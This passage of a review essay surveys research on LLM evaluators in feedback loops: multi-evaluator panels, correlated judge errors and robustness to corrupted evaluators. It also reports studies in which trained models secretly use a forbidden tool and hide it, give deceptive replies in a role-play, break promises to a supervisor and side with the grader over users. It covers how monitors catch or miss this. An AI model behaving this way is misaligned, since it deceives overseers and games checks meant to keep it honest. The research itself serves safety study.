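| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 100.0 | 33.2 | 0.0 |

The models almost never used the tool at first and almost always used it after training. The reward came from an exact comparison of answers, not an LLM evaluator. An LLM evaluator that received only the final answer would also have had no record of the tool use, however capable it was.

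Li and colleagues build on an earlier theoretical result about when this can happen. A worse strategy can beat the best one only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the best one, by at least the difference in their true value. In these experiments, at most about 47% of answers were correct without the forbidden tool, for an expected reward of 0.47. Using the tool can bring a reward close to 1. If answers obtained that way are really worth nothing, the evaluator overrates them by about 1, far more than the 0.47 lost by not working honestly.

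Each answer also had to include a statement of its sources. After training, the models used the tool and hid that they had done so in 5–15% of all cases, so the statement usually gave some sign of what they had done. An evaluator that read the statement could have noticed much of the cheating without seeing the full record.

#### Seeing everything is not enough

An evaluator may miss the problem even when it has a complete record. Li and colleagues continued training the models that had learned to cheat, this time with a penalty. A monitor, another copy of the same base model, read the full record and reported dishonest behaviour. A separate model checked each report against the record before applying the penalty.

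With a fixed monitor, the models still used the forbidden tool in 48.0% (Gemma), 97.3% (Qwen3-4B) and 24.8% (Qwen3-8B) of cases. When the monitor was trained alongside the generator, all three figures fell to 0.0%, and the models answered 38–47% of questions correctly without the tool. The monitors had access to the same information in both conditions, so the difference came from how well they used it.

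Results from a role-playing task support the same point. In one scenario, the model plays an accountant whose private log records that it deliberately miscalculated a client's tax returns. The client asks why the tax authorities are auditing him. A reward model scored the replies and could also read the log and the accountant's reasoning. After training, all three models scored much higher. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which Li and colleagues used to measure deception, still classed 93.4% of Gemma's replies and 76.7% of Qwen3-4B's as deceptive, about the same as before training. Qwen3-8B's figure fell from 69.0% to 30.9%.

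In Li and colleagues' question-answering task, training for task success drove deception to nearly 100%. They write that this happened on all tasks, but their other results don't support that. In a shopping task with two forbidden tools, the models already used the tools before training and used them less often afterwards, at about one call per purchase.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training may also teach a model to pay attention to its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks a high score and one that seeks to do the task well behave identically whenever the scoring is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring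 whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards code written in style A and users prefer style B. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B)

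A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The users need to have the opposite preference, because otherwise a model might adopt the grader's style by treating the grader's preference as the users' own.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. Its preferences among the other three changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

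The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the job then turns out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
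|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped it, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the opposite.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The larger gaps in the cheating versions support the measure and suggest that learning to cheat can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

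The evidence that attention to the grader grows during training comes from one run of one model. It clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions learning more from the documents, and concluded that none explained the change well.

They also didn't run a feedback loop or measure whether the quality of the work fell. But a generator with this tendency would be risky in such a loop, because it would learn more from every critique about what the evaluator rewards. It could exploit an evaluator even if the two shared no weaknesses or history.

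These results also weaken the hope that better models will solve the problem, which GPT-4's smaller gap in the essay experiment had raised. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides capability, and more reinforcement learning can make a model both more capable and more attentive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues point to a June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In that test set-up, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

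## Does dividing the evaluation among several evaluators help?

A generator can satisfy a single evaluator by exploiting one weakness, so one defence is to use several evaluators and hope that their weaknesses differ. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues applied this idea to text-based optimisation with AIME, a method that divides the evaluation by topic. One evaluator looks only for logic errors, another only for syntax errors and so on, and the system joins their comments end to end into one critique.

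They compared six such evaluators with a single evaluator instructed to cover all six topics: correctness, logic, syntax, readability, running time and redundant code. Both versions used GPT-4o for every role, ran in loops built with TextGrad and started from the same code. The single evaluator could write up to 3,600 tokens and each of the six could write up to 600, so the total limit was the same. The loops ran for ten rounds on LeetCodeHard, a set of 39 difficult programming problems, and on the first 20 problems of HumanEval, an easier set. The evaluators did not see the tests or their results.

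### Far more objections, slightly better code

Patel and colleagues measured how often the evaluators noticed a fault in rounds where the code failed at least one test. The error detection rate is the share of those rounds in which the critique contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "has a logical error" or "incorrect". The table shows percentages averaged over three trials.

| Dataset | Errors detected: one evaluator | Errors detected: six | Tests passed: one evaluator | Tests passed: six |
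|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCodeHard | 31.4 | 91.1 | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| HumanEval | 8.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 | 93.2 |

The researchers repeated the comparison at five temperatures (a setting that controls how much an LLM's output varies). The largest gap in detection rates on LeetCodeHard was 62 percentage points (29.5% versus 91.9%).

One example shows how the division can help. The task was to find the quickest route across a grid, and the code failed every test. The single evaluator found "no apparent logic errors". Of the six evaluators, the correctness evaluator also assessed the solution as apparently correct, but the logic evaluator found a mistake in how the code timed each move. The next version in the six-evaluator loop passed every test, while the code in the single-evaluator loop still failed them all.

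The detection rates probably exaggerate the advantage, though. The list of phrases includes "has issue", "flaw" and "appears to be mostly correct", so a complaint about readability could count as detecting a bug. Six evaluators also tend to write more in total, which gives them more chances to use a listed phrase. The measure covers only rounds with faulty code, so it doesn't count wrong rejections, and an evaluator that called every program incorrect would score 100%.

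The gain in working code was much smaller. On LeetCodeHard, the 5.6-point gain amounts to about five more tests passed out of roughly 86. In the paper's abstract, the success rate is up to 16% higher than with one evaluator, but the largest gap in its tables is 6.7 points. Patel and colleagues suggest that the LLM that turns the critique into advice may detect some errors by itself and ignore a mistaken approval.

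The success rates also use the best code from any round, as judged by the hidden tests. If a false complaint in round four broke a program that worked in round three, the program would still count as a success. A real loop without those tests could not pick out the best version, so the experiment can't show how much damage AIME's extra objections do.

### Is it the number of evaluators or what they look for?

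Patel and colleagues also varied the topics. The figures are the percentages of LeetCodeHard tests passed.

| Topics | One evaluator for all of them | One evaluator for each |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| Correctness, logic and syntax | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| Readability, running time and redundancy | 80.7 | 77.4 |

Most of AIME's advantage disappears when the single evaluator has fewer topics to cover (second row). Removing three topics from its instructions raised the score by 4.1 points, whereas dividing all six topics among six evaluators raised it by 5.6. The results varied by one or two points between trials, so we can't tell which change helped more. Much of AIME's benefit may come from preventing comments about style from crowding out the search for bugs, and a shorter list of topics does nearly the same with one evaluator instead of six. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) investigates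 a similar problem in prompt optimisation, where advice about one criterion dilutes advice about others.

In the third row, no evaluator was assigned to find bugs, and the single evaluator did better than the specialists. Perhaps it strayed from its instructions and mentioned some bugs anyway, while the specialists kept to their topics. The choice of topics therefore matters more when the evaluation is divided, because a fault outside every specialist's topic is easier to miss.

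When these three specialists also learned which tests had failed and why, their score rose from 77.4% to 89.3%, as high as the full panel scored without test results. These appear to be the same tests used for scoring, so the comparison favours the three specialists. Even so, reliable information about failures seems to have made up for the missing evaluators.

Raising the number of correctness evaluators from one to three and then to six also increased the detection rate. But six evaluators on different topics gave better detection and better code than six correctness evaluators.

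### An evaluator with orders to approve everything

Patel and colleagues then corrupted an evaluator. They told AIME's correctness evaluator to say that the code works "no matter what", and gave the single evaluator the same order for its comments on correctness. They measured

robustness = 1 − |relative change in the error detection rate|

If detection falls from 90% to 81%, or from 30% to 27%, the relative change is −10% and the robustness is 0.9. AIME's robustness was 16% higher than the single evaluator's on LeetCodeHard and about the same on HumanEval.

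This was a mild test for AIME, because five of its six evaluators still worked normally, while the other system's only evaluator was corrupted. AIME should also handle an evaluator that approves everything better than any other faulty kind, since the remaining evaluators can still report faults. An evaluator that reports nonexistent faults would be harder to handle, because its false reports would go straight into the combined critique.

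The measure is relative, and on HumanEval the single evaluator detected only about 8% of errors to begin with, so a small change in detection looks large. Because the measure takes the absolute value of the change, it also counts an increase in detection as a loss of robustness. Patel and colleagues didn't report how much the corrupted evaluator lowered the quality of the final code, so their result applies only to the critique.

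### What the theorem proves

The paper also offers a theorem in support of using several evaluators. Let *e\** be the evaluation that an ideal evaluator would give, and let *e*₁ to *e*ₖ be the evaluations from *k* real ones. The theorem assumes that the system combines these as a weighted average, with weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1. It then bounds the gap between the expected ideal evaluation and the expected combined one:

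gap ≤ |*e\**| × *d*(ideal evaluator, mixture of the real evaluators)

The mixture is equivalent to choosing evaluator *i* at random with probability α*ᵢ* and using its evaluation. The total variation distance *d*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the ideal evaluator and the mixture assign to the same event.

In the proof, the distance limits how far the mixture's expected evaluation can be from the ideal one. The weighted average has the same expected value as the mixture, so the same limit applies to it.

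Patel and colleagues assume that the evaluators are independent, but their proof never uses this assumption. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when all the evaluators make the same mistakes. The theorem therefore can't show that independent evaluators are better than six that always agree.

Adding another evaluator can make the evaluation worse. Suppose the code is faulty and the ideal evaluator always reports the fault. One real evaluator reports it 90% of the time, so its distance from the ideal is 0.1. Adding a poor evaluator that reports it 10% of the time, with equal weight, gives a mixture that reports it 50% of the time, and the distance rises to 0.5. If the weights could be adjusted, the poor evaluator could get a weight of zero, but AIME gives each evaluator the same share of the tokens, which is meant to represent equal weights.

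The bound can also fail to reflect a real benefit. If the right score is 7 and two evaluators always give 6 and 8, their average is exactly right. But neither gives a 7, so the distance is at its maximum of 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

A more basic difficulty is that joining the evaluators' texts isn't the same as averaging their verdicts. In the grid example, one evaluator reported a logic error and another judged the code correct. An average would fall halfway between those verdicts, but the combined critique contained a specific complaint that the generator could act on. AIME seems to help because one evaluator can report an error that the others don't, and the theorem doesn't cover this effect.

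### How many objections should it take to reject an output?

If any one evaluator can reject an output, an output is accepted only when all of them approve it. Suppose six evaluators make independent errors, and each misses half of the faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. All six will miss a faulty output with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But the chance that at least one rejects a correct output is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

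A panel can also require more than one objection before rejecting an output. The best number depends on how the loop ends, and the two-state model of right and wrong answers can show how much. Suppose half of the outputs are correct at the start. When the panel rejects a faulty output, the generator repairs it 30% of the time. When the panel rejects a correct one, the generator breaks it 37% of the time, GPT-4o's rate in the earlier example. The last two columns give the final share of correct outputs, first for a loop that stops at the first approval (or after ten rounds), then for one that always runs ten rounds and keeps the last version.

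| Rule for rejecting | Faulty outputs passed | Correct outputs rejected | Correct at the end: stops at approval | Correct at the end: always ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 50% | 10% | 60% | 76% |
| Any 1 of 6 objects | 1.6% | 47% | 91% | 63% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 11% | 11% | 84% | 85% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 34% | 1.6% | 68% | 92% |
| Majority (4 of 6) | 66% | 0.1% | 57% | 83% |

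The strictest rule does best in a loop that stops at the first approval, because a wrong acceptance there is final. It does worse than a single evaluator in a loop that always runs ten rounds, because a fault missed in one round can still be caught in the next, while every wrong rejection puts a correct output at risk.

A majority vote passes more faulty outputs than a single evaluator does. If each evaluator notices only half of the faults, four out of six are fairly unlikely to notice the same fault.

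If any evaluator can object, the loop that stops at approval also needs more evaluations. It takes about four rounds on average, or 24 evaluations, compared with 1.5 evaluations with a single evaluator.

All these figures assume that errors are independent between evaluators and between rounds. If the panel repeats the same false complaint in every round, it will never approve the correct output, and the generator will probably break that output eventually. AIME's evaluators were all GPT-4o, so they may well have shared some errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy because the evaluators' votes were not independent.

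### Strict panels in practice

Studies of mathematical proofs support strict rules when the evaluators are good. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had one model check the same proof several times. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, majority voting made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof if any check found an error improved results steadily as the number of checks rose.

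Another way to divide the work is by location in the proof instead of by topic. An evaluator reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of faulty proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. It used 2.4 times as many tokens as a single check. Reading the whole proof twelve times gave slightly better results but used twelve times as many tokens as a single check.

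Some of the rejections looked wrong only because the human graders had made mistakes. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the graders had marked correct. GPT-5-mini had found a critical error that the graders had missed in 10 of them and a minor error in 6, and its complaints about the other 4 were nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. A strict panel of weak evaluators could therefore give the generator many false complaints.

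Huang and colleagues also used strict checking inside a loop, in which Gemini 3 Pro revised its proofs until the evaluator accepted them. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's first attempts earned 13 of 42 points. The loop raised this to 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and to 22 with the method that examines smaller and smaller parts. One problem's score fell from 6 to 4 in both loops. The comparison had no loop with only one check per round, so some of the gain may come simply from revising. On another set of problems, some correct solutions became wrong but overall accuracy still rose considerably, which fits the calculation for a loop that stops at approval.

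*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and treats the number of checks as adjustable. Designers can run more checks when missed errors are the bigger concern and fewer when false alarms are.

A panel can also be made up of different models, although a large panel may catch fewer faults than its strictest member. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs judge feedback that other LLMs had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject feedback, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

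The threshold of four also came from comparing the votes with human labels. Someone running a loop without such labels would have to guess the threshold, and the calculation above suggests that a bad guess can be worse than using a single evaluator.

Missing verdicts can also distort a majority vote. Jain and colleagues used each panel to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, but about 9.7% of the evaluators' verdicts were unusable at first, mostly because of formatting problems. The majority vote's estimate was off by up to 14.8 points before they repaired the data and up to 4.8 points afterwards. The four-objection rule was barely affected, since it counts only explicit objections.

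Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested every possible panel of one to six evaluators drawn from six open models. The panels judged 492 database queries and accepted a query only if every member approved it. Running the queries on ten databases showed which ones were right. The researchers scored each panel by

*J* = (share of right queries accepted) − (share of wrong queries accepted)

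*J* equals 1 − *m* − *f*, the factor that determines how well an evaluator's scores separate good prompts from bad ones. The best single evaluators had a *J* just below 0.4, and the best panels of two or three did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer right ones. At every panel size, it mattered a lot which models were included. The best panels often included the two gpt-oss models, which were also the strongest at writing queries, and adding a weak model usually made a panel worse.

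The best panel also depended on which model had written the query. Ullah and Serwadda therefore recommend testing a panel on output from the generator it will judge. In an optimisation loop, this probably means retesting the panel as the generator's output changes.

### Combining scores and combining critiques

Some panels give marks, which the system can average. This works well when the evaluators are merely imprecise, but badly when one of them is far off. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, derive the expected error of the average for a panel in which each evaluator sometimes fails:

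expected error = (1/*N*) × sum over the evaluators of α*ᵢ*(μ*ᵢ* − *y\**)

Here *N* is the number of evaluators, *y\** is the right score, α*ᵢ* is now the chance that evaluator *i* fails, and μ*ᵢ* is its average score when it fails. Suppose five evaluators mark an answer that deserves 8 out of 10. Four give it 8, and the fifth produces a badly formatted reply that the software records as 0. The average is 6.4, but the median (the middle score) is still 8.

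Unreadable replies averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest evaluator failed on 33% of the multilingual examples.

Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, which extends the median to evaluators that mark several criteria at once. Each evaluator's marks define a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Distant points shift it less than they shift the average. It tolerates arbitrary failures in fewer than half of the evaluators.

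One experiment compared the geometric median and the average as ways to combine marks from 13 open models, after replacing some of the marks with artificial errors. The geometric median was about 19% more accurate when a failing evaluator gave each criterion either the lowest or the highest mark at random, but the average was better when the errors were ordinary imprecision.

The paper also shows that a single failing evaluator can push the average arbitrarily far from the truth, but only by giving scores outside the allowed scale, which a simple check can discard. With five evaluators and scores from 0 to 10, one bad evaluator can move the average by at most 2 points, which is still enough to decide which of two similar prompts an optimiser keeps.

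Small panels may bring most of the benefit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of up to five evaluators on judgements of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell with each added evaluator, and adding the second reduced it most. But the best single evaluator can match a panel. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, cites a study in which the best evaluator scored 0.75 on a measure of agreement and the panel scored 0.74. The paper warns against averaging when one member is an outlier on the most dangerous cases, and instead uses psychologists' corrections to select an evaluator for each criterion.

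None of these rules applies directly to written critiques, which have no average or median. Joining the critiques together, as AIME does, keeps a useful comment that only one evaluator made, but it also keeps every false comment and leaves an LLM to resolve the contradictions.

A majority vote would not make sense for AIME's specialists either, because they check different things. If the logic evaluator finds a bug, the other five finding nothing wrong with syntax, style or speed is not evidence against it. Voting is more suitable when several evaluators check the same thing. A loop could use two or three evaluators for correctness, require a certain number of them to object before revising, and then pass on their specific objections.

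### Corrupted members inside a working loop

Each later study covers part of what AIME left untested. Acharya and colleagues corrupted evaluators but used them only to score fixed answers. The mathematical loops did revise answers, but nobody corrupted their evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes, as future work, an evaluator with several opposing personas for its prompt optimiser.

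The closest experiment used a faulty worker instead of a faulty evaluator. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in teams of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o agents, usually the agent that wrote the code or solved the problem. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams where each agent passed its work to the next, by 10.5% where the agents discussed the work as equals, and by 5.5% where a higher-level agent compared several answers.

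They attribute the smaller loss to that higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same work and so has a better chance of noticing an error in one of them. That agent was not the faulty one in these experiments. If it were, its errors would affect the final choice however many good answers it received. In AIME, one LLM turns all six critiques into advice, so corrupting that LLM could similarly undo the benefit of having six evaluators.

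## How independent are the errors of different LLM evaluators?

A panel can correct one evaluator's mistake only if enough of the others avoid it. The classic argument for voting, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, assumes that voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each voter also chooses correctly between two answers more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90%.

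Majority voting lowers accuracy when evaluators are usually wrong and their errors are independent. If nine such evaluators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time. Even good evaluators can be usually wrong on one kind of output, such as code with a subtle security hole. If nine evaluators always make the same mistakes, their majority is exactly as accurate as any one of them.

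### From correlation to effective votes

To measure how far errors overlap, researchers write a 1 for each item an evaluator gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation φ between two evaluators' lists. It is 0 if the two err together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always err together. For two evaluators with the same error rate *e*,

chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = *e* + φ(1 − *e*)

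If two LLM evaluators are each wrong on 30% of items and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.4, the second is wrong on 58% of the items that the first gets wrong.

The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a panel size. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their variance by *k*. If the errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* of its original value. Setting this equal to 1/*n*, the value for *n* independent evaluators, gives

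effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

This formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine LLM evaluators with an average φ of 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If the average correlation φ stays the same as the number of evaluators *k* grows, the panel's number of effective votes approaches an upper limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6.

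The formula describes the noise in an average but doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on half of all outputs. On a quarter of the outputs all three are wrong, and on each of the other three quarters a different evaluator is the only one wrong. φ is 0 for every pair, and the majority is right 75% of the time. Now suppose all three are right on one quarter, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. The error rates and correlations are the same, but the majority is right only 25% of the time.

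*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail at once. On one set of mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven developers included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

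The models were right 67.5% of the time on average. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. Kohli then simulated nine voters that had the same error patterns as the models on easy, medium and hard items but made their errors independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An optimisation loop that treats unanimous approval as near-certainty would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of error on a task like this one.

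Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI has the same format as the first. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the better explanation of two events, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two replies. Of the four datasets, RewardBench is the closest to what an evaluator does in a feedback loop. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Weighted by accuracy | Best single model | If errors were independent |
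|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Giving more accurate models more weight made almost no difference. Another established method, which infers each model's reliability from the pattern of votes, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI to 89.5%. That closed about 11% of the gap to independent voters, the most of any stable method. Weighting models by the correlations between them closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

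Comparing the panel with the best single model slightly favours the single model, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it. Someone without labels might choose a weaker one. On MNLI, the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points, so using the panel was better on average than picking one of its members at random.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

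### How much of the shared error is ambiguity?

Kohli's items were unusually ambiguous. The sample contained equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement between people, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If people split 51 to 49 on an item, every model that chooses the minority label counts as wrong, and the models appear to share an error. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that random noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share.

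Kohli's comparison with human annotators shows how much this can matter. Kohli simulated ten annotators by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that people had given. The simulated annotators shared no training and did not influence each other, yet under the formula the ten counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because they tended to miss the majority label on the same ambiguous items. For the same reason, probably no panel could reach the 94% figure for independent voters on these items.

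But ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the models had so few effective votes. They had about half as many as the simulated annotators, and still only 2.67 on the 179 clearest items. The number was even lower on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut.

The errors of newer models are still far from independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Kohli's formula gave 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes for all 32 together. The researchers also compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human labels instead of the majority label. By that measure, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li, Yu and Li estimate that doubling the panel to 64 models would raise that number by at most about 0.1.

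### Panels that beat their best member

*SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), used 21 evaluators (seven models with three prompts each) to check 12,726 product descriptions. Each evaluator decided whether a claim such as "colour: silver" was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. The evaluators had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent evaluators. Their majority vote was still right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single evaluator.

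However, the panel's own verdicts helped determine the labels used to score it. When its verdict matched the label that the data generator had intended, which happened for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted that label without human review. In a later audit of 400 of these cases, one expert overturned 3.0% and a second overturned 1.2%. Counting such errors against the panel would lower its accuracy to roughly 93% or 94%. The best single evaluator's score would also change by an unknown amount, so the panel's real lead could be well under three points. Neither expert overturned any of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the audit, so unanimous verdicts were much more reliable here than on Kohli's ambiguous sentences.

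*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is an important source of the idea that panels beat single evaluators. It combined three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) into a panel and compared the panel with GPT-4. The first three rows of the table show agreement with human graders on factual questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last row shows the correlation with a public ranking of chatbots.

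| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost less than a seventh as much. It only slightly outperformed its best member on two of the question sets and did worse on the third. GPT-4 may also have had an unsuitable prompt, since its score on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to overthink. The evaluators had reference answers for all three question sets, so they mainly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, which is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

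Kohli reconciles the two sets of results by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average evaluator. But Verga and colleagues' tables list each panel member separately, and the panel beats the best member in three of four tests.

A better explanation may be that correlation is only part of what decides whether a panel helps. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an exact formula for three voters, which amounts to

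error rate of the majority = 3*D* − 2*F*

Here *D* is the share of items that both voters in a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and *F* is the share that all three get wrong. An item that all three get wrong is counted in all three pairs, so the formula subtracts it twice.

Suppose three evaluators each have an error rate of 20%, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is 0.39. The average probability that a pair are both wrong, *D*, is then about 10.2%. If the probability that all three are wrong, *F*, is 7%, the majority is wrong about 17% of the time, which is less often than any single evaluator. Now suppose two of the evaluators have an error rate of 30% instead, with the same correlation. *D* rises to about 14.5%, and if *F* is 10%, the majority is wrong 23.5% of the time. The evaluator with the 20% error rate would do better alone, because the two weaker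 ones outvote it too often when it is right.

Differences in ability between panel members may also explain why Kim found so few successful panels among models that answer questions. In every group of three, a weaker model was sometimes right where the strongest was wrong, but the majority vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups on the three benchmarks. Kim tested every possible group from pools of 20 to 30 models, so many groups probably combined one strong model with two weaker ones.

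### Where shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) is the largest study of why LLMs make the same errors. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, two models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

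Errors in the tests' answer keys may explain part of that last pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error, and this happens more often with accurate models.

Kohli likewise found that choosing models from different developers helps little. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Pairs from the same developer were on average only 0.05 more correlated than other pairs. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models had.

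Scarinci and colleagues report a bigger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But they used only one model per family, so 0.53 is the correlation between different prompts for the same model. AIME's role-specific evaluators were also one model with different prompts, although their roles differed more than Scarinci and colleagues' prompts did.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why models from competing companies make similar errors: developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback, and build them on the same basic architecture. These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The paper found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because if three sensible forecasters each give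 an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 percentage points in the same direction.

Shared errors also distort the scores an evaluator gives the generator. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Models weaker than the evaluator, especially related ones, were marked too high because the evaluator accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Stronger models were marked too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An optimisation loop could therefore underrate its generator once the generator surpasses the evaluator.

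### Choosing evaluators that err differently

Using different models seems to work better than giving one model different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with one prompt each scored 91.8% on average, and one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. Three models with three prompts each reached 93.7%, so nine of the 21 evaluators provided most of the benefit.

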